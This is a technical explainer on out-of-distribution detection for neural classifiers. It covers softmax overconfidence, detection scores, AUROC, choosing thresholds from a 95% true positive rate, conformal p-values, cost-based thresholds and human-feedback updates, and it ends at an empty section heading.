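# Out-of-distribution detection for neural classifiers: the detection problem, the choice of threshold, and the AUPR and FPR-at-95%-TPR metrics

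## The problem: rejecting unfamiliar inputs by a confidence score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data, so that a system can set aside the model's output on them. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Researchers study OOD detection mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into animal species or scans into diagnoses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives two examples of why the task matters. A diagnostic system with no class for a patient's disease will return some other disease, and a driving system in an unknown scene should hand control to a person instead of acting on an arbitrary guess.

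The trouble starts with how a classifier produces its output. For an input $x$, a neural classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one per class. These raw numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest share, $p_k(x)$. Training pushes $p_k(x)$ toward the probability that $x$ belongs to class $k$, but only for the kind of data in the training set. The sum in the denominator includes only the known classes, with no entry for "none of these", so their shares add up to one for any input, and the prediction is always a known class.

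Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane. It has to output "cat" or "dog". If the airplane shares a feature that separated cats from dogs in training, the classifier can assign one class a much higher probability than the other, rather than the even split that would suggest doubt.

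### High confidence on noise

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that a classifier can be more confident on noise than on real inputs it misclassifies. They trained a small network, with three layers of 256 units each, on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and then fed it images of random Gaussian noise. The network's average probability for the digit it predicted was 91% on the noise. It misread about 1.7% of the real test digits, and its average probability on those was 86%.

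Part of the explanation is that the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. If the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by 4.5, the top class gets a probability of $90/(90+9)$, or about 91%, since $e^{4.5} \approx 90$. If the lead is only 2.25, the top class gets about 51%. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the logits close together on inputs that never occur in the training data.

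For one large family of networks there is a theorem to this effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks whose units use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now pick a direction $x$ and move outward along $\alpha x$ for growing $\alpha$. Past some point the path stays in a single region for good, where

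$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

for some fixed vectors $v_k$ and constants $a_k$. The gap between the top logit and any other then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the top probability tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same vector $v_k$ within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to tone down confidence, doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit.

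Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an input cannot move outward forever. It also doesn't cover the MNIST network above, which used a smooth relative of ReLU. Hein and colleagues also prove that networks built from radial basis functions, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, give every class a probability of roughly $1/K$ far from the data, so the problem isn't inherent in classification.

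So a confidence of 91% is, by itself, almost no evidence that the input is a digit. It is much more useful when compared with the confidence on other inputs, since most digits in the same experiment scored even higher. A randomly chosen test digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image in about 90% of pairs. The figure was 99% for uniform noise and 85% for typeface characters, which look much more like handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their method on this. They used the top probability both to predict whether a classifier will get a test input wrong and to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The second problem is OOD detection.

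### What counts as out-of-distribution

"A different distribution" is vague, since photographs can differ in many ways that don't matter. Benchmarks usually define the difference by labels. An input is ID if its true label is in the set of known classes, $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$, and OOD otherwise. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a picture of an apple is OOD.

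Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers 40 detection methods, use this rule for image classification. They also remark that they could find no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, and supply one. It concerns pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. A distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}}$ is out-of-distribution relative to $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$ if for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a region $R$ of such pairs with

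$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

This means that for any share of the OOD data, however large, some region contains that share and has negligible ID probability. Taken literally, the condition is strict, because a probability below every positive $\varepsilon$ is zero. The paper's example is a photograph of a car with the label "car", which has no chance of appearing in a dataset of animals.

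An input with a new label is always OOD under the formal definition, because the ID distribution puts no probability on pairs with labels outside the known set. But an input with a known label can also be OOD under that definition. For example, a classifier of dogs and other animals might be trained only on sharp photographs and then given heavily blurred photographs of dogs. The ID distribution puts almost no probability on pairs of a heavily blurred image and the label "dog", so the formal definition counts them as OOD, while the label rule counts them as ID because "dog" is a known class. Both would count them as ID if the training set had contained many blurred photographs.

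Zhang and colleagues use the label as the criterion here, despite their own definition. They argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good system should recognise it as one. A change that alters how the input looks but not its true class is usually called covariate shift, while the arrival of new classes is called semantic shift. Li and colleagues count both as distribution shifts that a detector might target, and insist that anyone building a detector decide which is meant. The choice matters because rejecting the blurred dog is a mistake under the label rule but a success under the distributional one. Since benchmarks mostly score by label, ID and OOD have their label-based meaning from here on.

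The terminology is not fully settled. "Open-set recognition" names a very similar problem. Lu and colleagues distinguish it from OOD detection because it deals with new classes from the same domain as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues think that the two pursue essentially the same goal, and that separating their literatures has done harm because each develops and compares its methods on its own benchmarks.

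### The decision rule and the scores

A detector consists of a confidence score $S$, which assigns a number to each input, and a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \quad \text{otherwise reject } x.$$

If the detector accepts $x$, the system uses the classifier's prediction. If it rejects $x$, the system uses a fallback, and Hein and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who checks the diagnosis and a car's redundant sensors. Some papers reverse the direction of the score. In OpenOOD v1.5, a high score means "likely OOD", and the detector flags any input whose score reaches the threshold. Multiplying the score by −1 converts one convention into the other.

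The first score in this line of work is the one that Hendrycks and Gimpel used on the noise images, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

It ranges from $1/K$, when all classes get equal shares, up to 1. It needs no retraining, no examples of OOD data and practically no computation beyond what the classifier does anyway, which goes some way to explaining why it remains the standard point of comparison. Many scores followed. Some use the logits directly, and others use distances between features, meaning the values in the network's last layer before the logits:

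- The maximum logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, keeps the overall level of the logits. The softmax discards it, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- The energy score, in the form $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, is a smoothed maximum that takes all the logits into account.
- The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and takes minus the distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the data.
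- The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from the input's features to the closest stored features of training inputs, again with a minus sign.

Li and colleagues object to all scores built on softmax probabilities or logits, because these measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, not whether the input is unfamiliar. They looked at photographs from ImageNet (a collection with 1,000 classes) that human annotators had given more than one valid label. These photographs are ID by any definition, but the networks' outputs on them were much less certain than on other ID images. When the researchers compared these photographs with images of new classes, logit-based scores were higher for the ID image in only about 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

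Scores based on distances between features have a different problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training did not reward features that separate dogs from cats, and the two animals' features overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score ranked the ID image above the dog image in 53.7% of pairs.

Li and colleagues claim that no adjustment of the score can fix this problem. To estimate how well any feature-based score could do, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ID and OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has, and tested it on held-out images. Even with the largest network in their study, it misordered more than 5% of ID-OOD pairs on a hard test set. This is decent evidence for their claim, although a nonlinear score on the same features could in principle do better. The weaker claim that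 a score computed from a network's features cannot recover a distinction the features do not contain seems hard to dispute. Li and colleagues also grant that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

### Four outcomes, two rates and a curve

Whatever the score, OOD detection with a threshold is a two-way classification with four possible outcomes. With ID as the positive class, they are:

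| | Accepted, $S(x) \ge \tau$ | Rejected, $S(x) < \tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| OOD input | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Which class to call positive is a convention, and OpenOOD v1.5 uses the opposite one. ID is the positive class below unless the text says otherwise. Two rates summarise the table:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + \text{FN}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{FP}}{\text{FP} + \text{TN}}$$

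The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. A good detector has a high TPR and a low FPR, but lowering $\tau$ raises both.

An invented example makes the trade-off concrete, and it will serve for later calculations too. Suppose the confidence score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ID inputs, and a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 2 on OOD inputs. (Such a score can take any value, so think of something based on logits or distances; the maximum softmax probability stays between 0 and 1.) OOD inputs score lower on average but spread more widely, and some of them score as high as typical ID inputs. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the rates are

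$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \Phi(-\tau), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\tau + 3}{2}\right)$$

and a few thresholds give:

| Threshold $\tau$ | TPR (ID accepted) | FPR (OOD accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| −2 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| −3 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Neither rate means much without the other. Zhang and colleagues state the formal aim of OOD detection as minimising the open space risk. In these terms, the risk is $\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + \text{TPR})$, the fraction of accepted inputs that are OOD when ID and OOD inputs are equally common. In the running example, the threshold that minimises it lies near 0.4, but a detector set there rejects about 65% of the ID inputs, so hardly anyone would want to use it. They note that people report other metrics in practice.

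The most common of these comes from plotting TPR against FPR as $\tau$ varies over all its values, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the detector rejects every input, to (1, 1), where it accepts every input. A score that carries no information gives the diagonal between these points, while a perfect score gives a curve that goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

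The area under this curve, AUROC, compresses it into one number: 50% for the useless score and 100% for the perfect one. It also has a direct meaning, which the comparisons of pairs above already used:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{ID}} > S_{\text{OOD}})$$

This is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. In the running example one can work it out by hand. The difference between two independent normal scores is itself normal, with mean $0 - (-3) = 3$ and variance $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. The probability that the difference is positive is therefore

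$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx \Phi(1.34) \approx 0.91.$$

The example detector's AUROC of 91% is "Excellent" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel give in a footnote, where the top rating starts at 90%, though they warn that the scale is debatable and imprecise. With the threshold at −2, the detector keeps nearly all ID inputs but also lets through almost a third of the OOD ones.

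*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the input under one distribution divided by its density under the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score achieves a higher TPR at any given FPR. A real detector can't compute this ratio because nobody knows the densities, but in the running example we know them for the score itself. The ratio of ID to OOD density peaks at a score of 1 and then falls, because the OOD scores spread more widely. Above about 3.4, an input is more likely to be OOD than ID if both kinds are equally common. The best rule based on this score would therefore accept a band of scores and reject those above it as well as those below. Here that makes almost no difference, since fewer than one OOD input in a thousand scores above 3.4.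 It would matter for a network that behaved as in the ReLU theorem, with its highest confidence on inputs far from the training data.

### Why not plain accuracy?

Accuracy, the fraction of inputs a detector gets right, is misleading when one class is far more common than the other, and Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected it at the outset for this reason. Suppose 990 of 1,000 inputs are ID and 10 are OOD. A detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no OOD inputs. The example detector with its threshold at −2 rejects about seven of the ten OOD inputs, but its accuracy is only 97.4% because it also rejects 2.3% of the ID inputs. Accuracy also changes with the mix of inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would have an accuracy of 83.4%, against 50% for accepting everything.

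TPR and FPR avoid this because each is computed on one class only, so the ROC curve and its area stay the same whatever the OOD share. But comparing two detectors by their rates still requires picking a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to reject an ID input compared with accepting an OOD one, which differs between a photo app and a hospital. Hendrycks and Gimpel were proposing a baseline for tasks in vision, language and speech, so they had no single application to base a threshold on. They used AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both cover all thresholds. They included the second because they considered AUROC less than ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. These areas make it possible to compare scores without agreeing on how bad each error is, but neither gives the value of $\tau$ that a detector needs in use.

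## Setting the threshold from a target true positive rate

The usual way to choose $\tau$ is to set a target TPR, the share of ID inputs the detector should accept, and find the threshold that gives this share on a sample of ID data. The target is most often 95%. Starting from the TPR is mainly convenient because whoever trained the classifier already has ID data, while the OOD inputs that will appear in use are mostly unknown beforehand, as Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*.

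### The quantile rule

The procedure goes as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ ID inputs as a validation set, and keep them out of the classifier's training.
2. Compute the score $S$ of each one.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$.
4. Compute $k = 0.05\,(n+1)$, rounded down, and set $\tau = s_{(k)}$. This is the 5th percentile of the scores, give or take one place in the ordering.
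5. Accept a new input $x$ if $S(x) \ge \tau$.

With 1,000 validation inputs, $k$ is 50, so the threshold is the 50th lowest score. The detector rejects the 49 inputs that score below it and accepts the other 951, or 95.1%. For a target of 99%, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

The confidence threshold for a TPR of 95% can be far below 95%, because the TPR does not measure confidence in a prediction. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a threshold of 38% for both a vision transformer and an older ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the maximum softmax probability as the score.

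The rule uses no OOD inputs, so it fixes the false alarm rate at about 5% of ID inputs but doesn't control the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. In the running example, ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts the threshold at −1.645. The OOD scores have mean −3 and standard deviation 2, and about 25% of them are above the threshold. If the OOD inputs were more like the ID data, with scores of mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the threshold would be the same and the detector would still reject 5% of ID inputs, but it would accept 74% of OOD inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the detector would accept 95% of both ID and OOD inputs.

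Real networks show differences just as large. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the maximum softmax probability at a TPR of 95%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 0.3% of Gaussian noise images but 45.6% of shrunken photographs from the TinyImageNet dataset. The same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, accepted 99.2% of the noise images.

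### How far off one validation set can be

Because the validation set is only a sample, the detector will accept about 95% of new ID inputs, not exactly 95%. The distribution of this error can be stated exactly and depends only on $n$ and $k$, as long as the validation and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution and ties between scores have probability zero.

To derive it, let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the score on ID inputs, so that $F(s)$ is the share of all ID inputs that score below $s$. The share of new ID inputs that the detector rejects is then $F(\tau) = F(s_{(k)})$. Applying $F$ to a random ID score gives a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, because by definition a share $u$ of ID inputs has $F(S) \le u$. And since $F$ preserves order, $F(s_{(k)})$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers. For this number to lie near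 $u$, one of the $n$ has to be near $u$, with $k-1$ of the others below it and $n-k$ above. Counting the ways to assign these roles gives the density

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}$$

which is the Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$ and its variance is

$$\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}.$$

The network, the score and the kind of data have all dropped out. For a target of 95% the numbers are:

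| Validation inputs $n$ | $k$ | Mean share of ID inputs rejected | Standard deviation | Range that holds 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.00% | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.00% | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 100 validation inputs, a nominal 5% can easily turn out to be 2% or 8%. With 1,000, the error is small enough for most purposes.

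Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this law on real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They split about 530,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset into 53 sets of 10,000. They used each set to choose a threshold meant to reject 10% of ID inputs, then measured the share of the remaining 520,000 or more images that it rejected. The 53 results scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. The predicted standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points.

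To be fairly sure of rejecting at most 5% of ID inputs, and not just 5% on average, one can pick a smaller $k$. The chance that the threshold $s_{(k)}$ rejects at most 5% of ID inputs equals the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ uniform numbers fall below 0.05, which is a binomial probability. For 90% confidence, the largest $k$ that works is 41 with $n = 1{,}000$ and 2 with $n = 100$. With $n = 100$, the detector then rejects only about 2% of ID inputs on average. A smaller $k$ also lets more OOD inputs through. In the running example, the share of OOD inputs accepted at a typical threshold rises from 25% to 26% with the larger validation set and to 32% with the smaller one.

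### The same rule as a conformal test

Statisticians have a name for this kind of procedure. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn the output of any model into a statement with a guaranteed error rate, by comparing a new case with held-out cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to the question of whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a reference sample. They call the held-out sample the calibration set, and it does the job of the validation set above. Each new input gets a p-value:

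$$\hat u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \le S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration inputs and $\#$ counts how many of them score no higher than $x$. A small p-value means that $x$ looks stranger than nearly all of the calibration inputs. If 12 of 1,000 calibration inputs score no higher, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. Rejecting every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 is the same as using the threshold $s_{(k)}$ with $k$ as in step 4.

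The guarantee is that, for an ID input $X$ and any level $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(\hat u(X) \le t\big) \le t.$$

The proof is short when there are no ties. The new input's score can take any of $n+1$ places when ranked with the $n$ calibration scores. If all $n+1$ inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, each place is equally likely. The detector rejects the input if its score takes one of the lowest $k$ places. The probability of this is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most 5%. Ties can only lower the probability of rejection. Novello and colleagues assume that the calibration and test data are exchangeable and that both are independent of the training data. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The argument doesn't require a good score or an accurate classifier.

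But the probability in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. Suppose that many hospitals each calibrate a detector on 100 of their own ID scans. On average across hospitals, the detectors reject no more than 5% of new ID scans. At about one hospital in forty, though, the detector rejects more than 9.9% of them, and it will keep doing so because its threshold is fixed. Bates and colleagues make this point about researchers who each have a single dataset and would take little comfort in the method working on average for others.

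They therefore construct larger, corrected p-values. For a user-chosen $\delta$, the inequality then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, for that set and all levels $t$ at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta = 0.1$, one version of the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The correction makes the detector reject fewer inputs, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The smaller $k$ above is the simpler version for people who use only one level.

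Novello and colleagues apply the correction to benchmark results, which also rest on finite samples. With $\delta = 0.01$, which gives 99% confidence that the false alarms are not understated, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on images close to CIFAR-10 drops from 87.7% to 86.6%. The drop is modest, but it is larger than many of the differences between competing methods, which are often a fraction of a point.

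Conformal p-values can also be used to limit the share of ID inputs among those the detector rejects. This share can be large even if the detector rejects only a small fraction of ID inputs. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a 5% rule rejects about 50 ID inputs and at most 10 OOD ones, so most rejections are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest is at most $\alpha i/m$, and rejects the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share is then at most $\alpha$, again averaged over calibration sets, even though the p-values depend on each other through the shared calibration data.

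When OOD inputs are rare, the procedure needs many calibration inputs, because no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and $\alpha = 10\%$, it rejects either nothing or at least ten inputs. It rejects exactly ten only if all ten score below every calibration input.

### What breaks the guarantee

Setting the threshold this way depends on the validation data being a fair sample of the ID inputs that arrive in use. The most avoidable mistake is to reuse training data for validation. A network tends to be more confident on images it trained on, so their scores are too high and the threshold is too. If training images scored half a standard deviation above new ones in the running example, $\tau$ would be −1.145 and the detector would reject 12.6% of new ID inputs instead of 5%. A milder version of the same mistake is to compare twenty scoring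 functions on the validation set, keep the one that looks best and set its threshold on the same data.

A single quantile can also hide large differences between classes. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, and the detector rejects 2% of the inputs in nine of them and 32% in the tenth, it rejects exactly 5% overall. The guarantee holds, but it is not much use to someone whose inputs mostly belong to the tenth class. In medicine, that class could well be the disease with the fewest training examples.

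The share of ID inputs rejected also depends on the class proportions. In the same example, if the tenth class grows from 10% to 40% of all ID inputs, the share rejected rises to 14%, even though the images look the same as before. Someone who knows the new proportions can correct for this by weighting the validation inputs to match. It also helps to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, since the detector doesn't know the true class, but this splits the validation data. With 1,000 inputs and ten classes, there are about 100 inputs per threshold, and the standard deviation is back at 2.1 points.

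Covariate shift is harder to deal with because it changes the scores themselves. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID, but a validation set of sharp photographs contains nothing like it. If blur lowered every score by one standard deviation in the running example, the detector would reject 26% of the blurred ID images. The conformal theorem doesn't cover these images, because it applies only to inputs from the distribution of the calibration data. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark includes tests with covariate-shifted ID images.

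An operator can monitor the share of inputs the detector rejects, but a rise could come from either more OOD inputs or a change in the ID data. Someone has to look at the rejected inputs to find out which.

### Tuning the threshold on OOD data

If OOD examples are available, the designer can use them to set the threshold instead. In the running example, $\tau$ has to rise to 0.29 to accept only 5% of the OOD inputs, and at that threshold the detector also rejects 61% of the ID inputs. The designer can then see how bad the trade-off is, which the quantile rule doesn't show.

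This approach relies on the OOD inputs in use resembling those in the sample. If inputs of the harder kind arrive instead, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the detector accepts about 10% of them at this threshold, twice the target. Vishwakarma and colleagues object to the approach because OOD data can change after deployment even when the ID data don't, so a small fixed sample collected beforehand guarantees little.

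OOD data can also affect the detector indirectly, through the settings of the score. Liang and colleagues' method, ODIN, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. For each OOD dataset, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of shift, and kept the combination that accepted the fewest held-out OOD images at a TPR of 95%. They tested on the remaining images. Once the settings are fixed, the threshold for a 95% TPR depends only on ID data, but the score was tuned on OOD images from the same dataset as the test images. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed unimportant in their experiments.

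Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X Methodology*, criticize designers of distance-based detectors for choosing thresholds without theoretical justification, by testing which value best separates some ID data from some OOD data. They replace the distance threshold with a statistical test on distances between features and a significance level. This gives the cut-off a meaning, but choosing a significance level of 5% is still a decision about how many false alarms to tolerate, and the actual false alarm rate will match it only as far as the test's assumptions hold for neural network features.

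### Weighing the two errors

In principle, one can derive the threshold from the consequences of each error. Let $\pi$ be the OOD share, meaning the fraction of all inputs that are OOD. Let $c_A$ be the extra cost of accepting an OOD input instead of rejecting it, and $c_R$ the extra cost of rejecting an ID input instead of accepting it. The average cost of errors per input is

$$\pi\, c_A\, \text{FPR} + (1-\pi)\, c_R\, (1-\text{TPR}).$$

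To minimise it, consider one input $x$ at a time. Write $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ for its probability density under each distribution. Accepting $x$ contributes $\pi\, c_A\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ to the average cost, and rejecting it contributes $(1-\pi)\, c_R\, p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)} > \frac{\pi\, c_A}{(1-\pi)\, c_R}.$$

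The left side is the likelihood ratio again. Paplhám and colleagues note that it is the best score whether one limits the rate of one error or weighs the two errors against each other, and that only the threshold differs. Only the right side depends on the application, and it goes up when OOD inputs become more common or more harmful.

If only a score is available, the same rule applies with the densities of the score in place of those of the input. In the running example the ratio at score $s$ is

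$$2\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-3s^2 + 6s + 9}{8}\right)$$

and with an OOD share of 1% the cheapest thresholds are as follows (leaving out the upper cut-off, which affects almost no inputs here):

| Cost of accepting an OOD input, relative to rejecting an ID input | Best $\tau$ | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −2.46 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 100 times | −1.41 | 92.1% | 21% |
| 1,000 times | reject everything | 0% | 0% |

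In the last row, the right side of the inequality is 10.1, but the ratio never exceeds 9.0 in this example. Even the most familiar-looking input is therefore too risky to accept, and the system would do better without the classifier.

The formula requires the OOD share, the two costs and the OOD density, and a designer rarely knows any of them well. It is easier to use in reverse, to find what a given threshold implies about the costs. At the 95% threshold of −1.645, the ratio is 0.65. With an OOD share of 1%, that threshold makes sense if accepting an OOD input is about 64 times as bad as rejecting an ID input. With a share of 10%, it makes sense if accepting an OOD input is about 6 times as bad. A designer who finds these figures absurd for their application has a reason to move the threshold, even without knowing exactly where to set it.

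### Updating the threshold from human feedback

In many systems where errors are dangerous, a person already reviews the rejected inputs and so learns which were really OOD. Vishwakarma and colleagues use these labels to control the FPR directly. They were motivated by the high FPR of the 95% rule, which by their account lets through between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs in the OpenOOD benchmark. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, report 32% to 91% for the tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

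The method starts with an infinite threshold, so that every input goes to an expert. From then on it handles each input as follows:

1. If the score is at or below the current threshold, an expert labels the input as ID or OOD.
2. If the score is above it, the system accepts the input, but with a small probability $p$ (0.2 in the experiments) it asks the expert for a label all the same.
3. The system uses all the confirmed OOD inputs so far to estimate the FPR at every possible threshold. An OOD input from step 2 counts $1/p$ times, here five times, to make up for the similar inputs that nobody checked.
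4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and moves to the lowest threshold at which the sum is still within the limit $\alpha$, such as 5%.

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of confirmed OOD inputs. It has to be wider than an ordinary confidence interval because the system uses it after every input and at every threshold, and one FPR estimate that is too low by chance would be enough to push the threshold too low. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the FPR stays within the limit at all times after an initial period. The proof assumes independent inputs, correct labels and fixed distributions. At a given threshold, the FPR would change if the kind of OOD input changed, but not if only the OOD share or the ID data did.

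The price is a long start. In simulations with an FPR limit of 5%, the system found its first usable threshold after this many inputs on average:

| OOD share | Inputs before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 20% | 1,770 |

Multiplying the columns gives about 350 OOD inputs in every row, so the system needs a fixed number of OOD examples. At an OOD share of 1%, an expert would have to label roughly 35,000 inputs to find that many. Getting within one percentage point of the 5% limit takes far longer, about 93,000 inputs at a share of 2.5%. These simulations used a narrower margin than the proof, with constants that the researchers tuned by simulation. They also used a $\delta$ of 0.2, which would allow the FPR to exceed the limit in one run out of five.

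If the kind of OOD input changes, old labels become misleading. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use only a window of the most recent confirmed OOD inputs. A shorter window lets the method detect the change sooner but keeps the margin wide, so the threshold stays higher than it needs to be. A more cautious variant resets the threshold to infinity when it detects a change and starts again.

Yamada and colleagues also use the labels to update the score. A small network takes the classifier's features and learns to separate ID data from the OOD inputs that experts have confirmed. The system discards the threshold learned in this training, computes a safe one as before, and adopts the new score only if the estimated TPR improves by a clear margin. In tests with CIFAR-10 and an OOD share of 20%, this version kept the FPR below 5%. When it started from the energy score, its TPR eventually improved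 by over 40% compared with the fixed-score version. It was slower at first because its margin is wider.

The drawback appeared when the researchers switched the OOD images halfway through from photographs of places to CIFAR-100. The learned score had specialised in the old images, and until it adapted, it let through more of the new ones than the fixed score did. The proof in *ASAT* also covers a different version of the algorithm from the one tested. The proven version estimates the FPR only from inputs that arrived after the current score was trained, while the tested version reuses old inputs and has a tuned margin. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this and leave mistaken labels and covariate shift to future work. The experimental results are encouraging, but I would not read them as a guarantee for a working system.

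### Why 95% and not 99%?

The 95% target is a convention and doesn't follow from the theory. Liang and colleagues were already using it in 2017 both to tune their detector and to report its FPR. With a 99% target, a system that receives 10,000 ID inputs a day would send 100 of them to its fallback instead of 500. But in the running example, the share of OOD inputs accepted would rise from 25% to 37%, and for the harder kind of OOD input from 74% to 91%. At an OOD share of 1%, a 99% target makes sense if accepting an OOD input is about 14 times as bad as rejecting an ID one, compared with 64 times for 95%. A photo app might well prefer 99%, and a hospital might want less than 95%.

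A 99% target is also harder to hit than a 95% target. Bates and colleagues point out that the spread of the rejected share, relative to the target rejection rate, shrinks with the square root of the number of validation inputs times that rate. With 1,000 validation inputs, the standard deviation is 14% of the target rate when the detector should reject 5% of ID inputs, and 31% when it should reject 1%. The 99% target needs about 5,000 validation inputs to match the relative precision that the 95% target has with 1,000.

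Errors in the validation set also have a larger effect at a 99% target than at 95%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 validation images are corrupted or don't belong to any known class, and these get the ten lowest scores. The 99% rule then sets the threshold at the highest of these ten scores, so the detector may reject hardly any genuine ID inputs, and it accepts any OOD input that scores above all ten bad images. The 95% rule sets the threshold at the 40th lowest of the 990 good scores, so the detector rejects about 4% of ID inputs instead of 5%.

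## The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate

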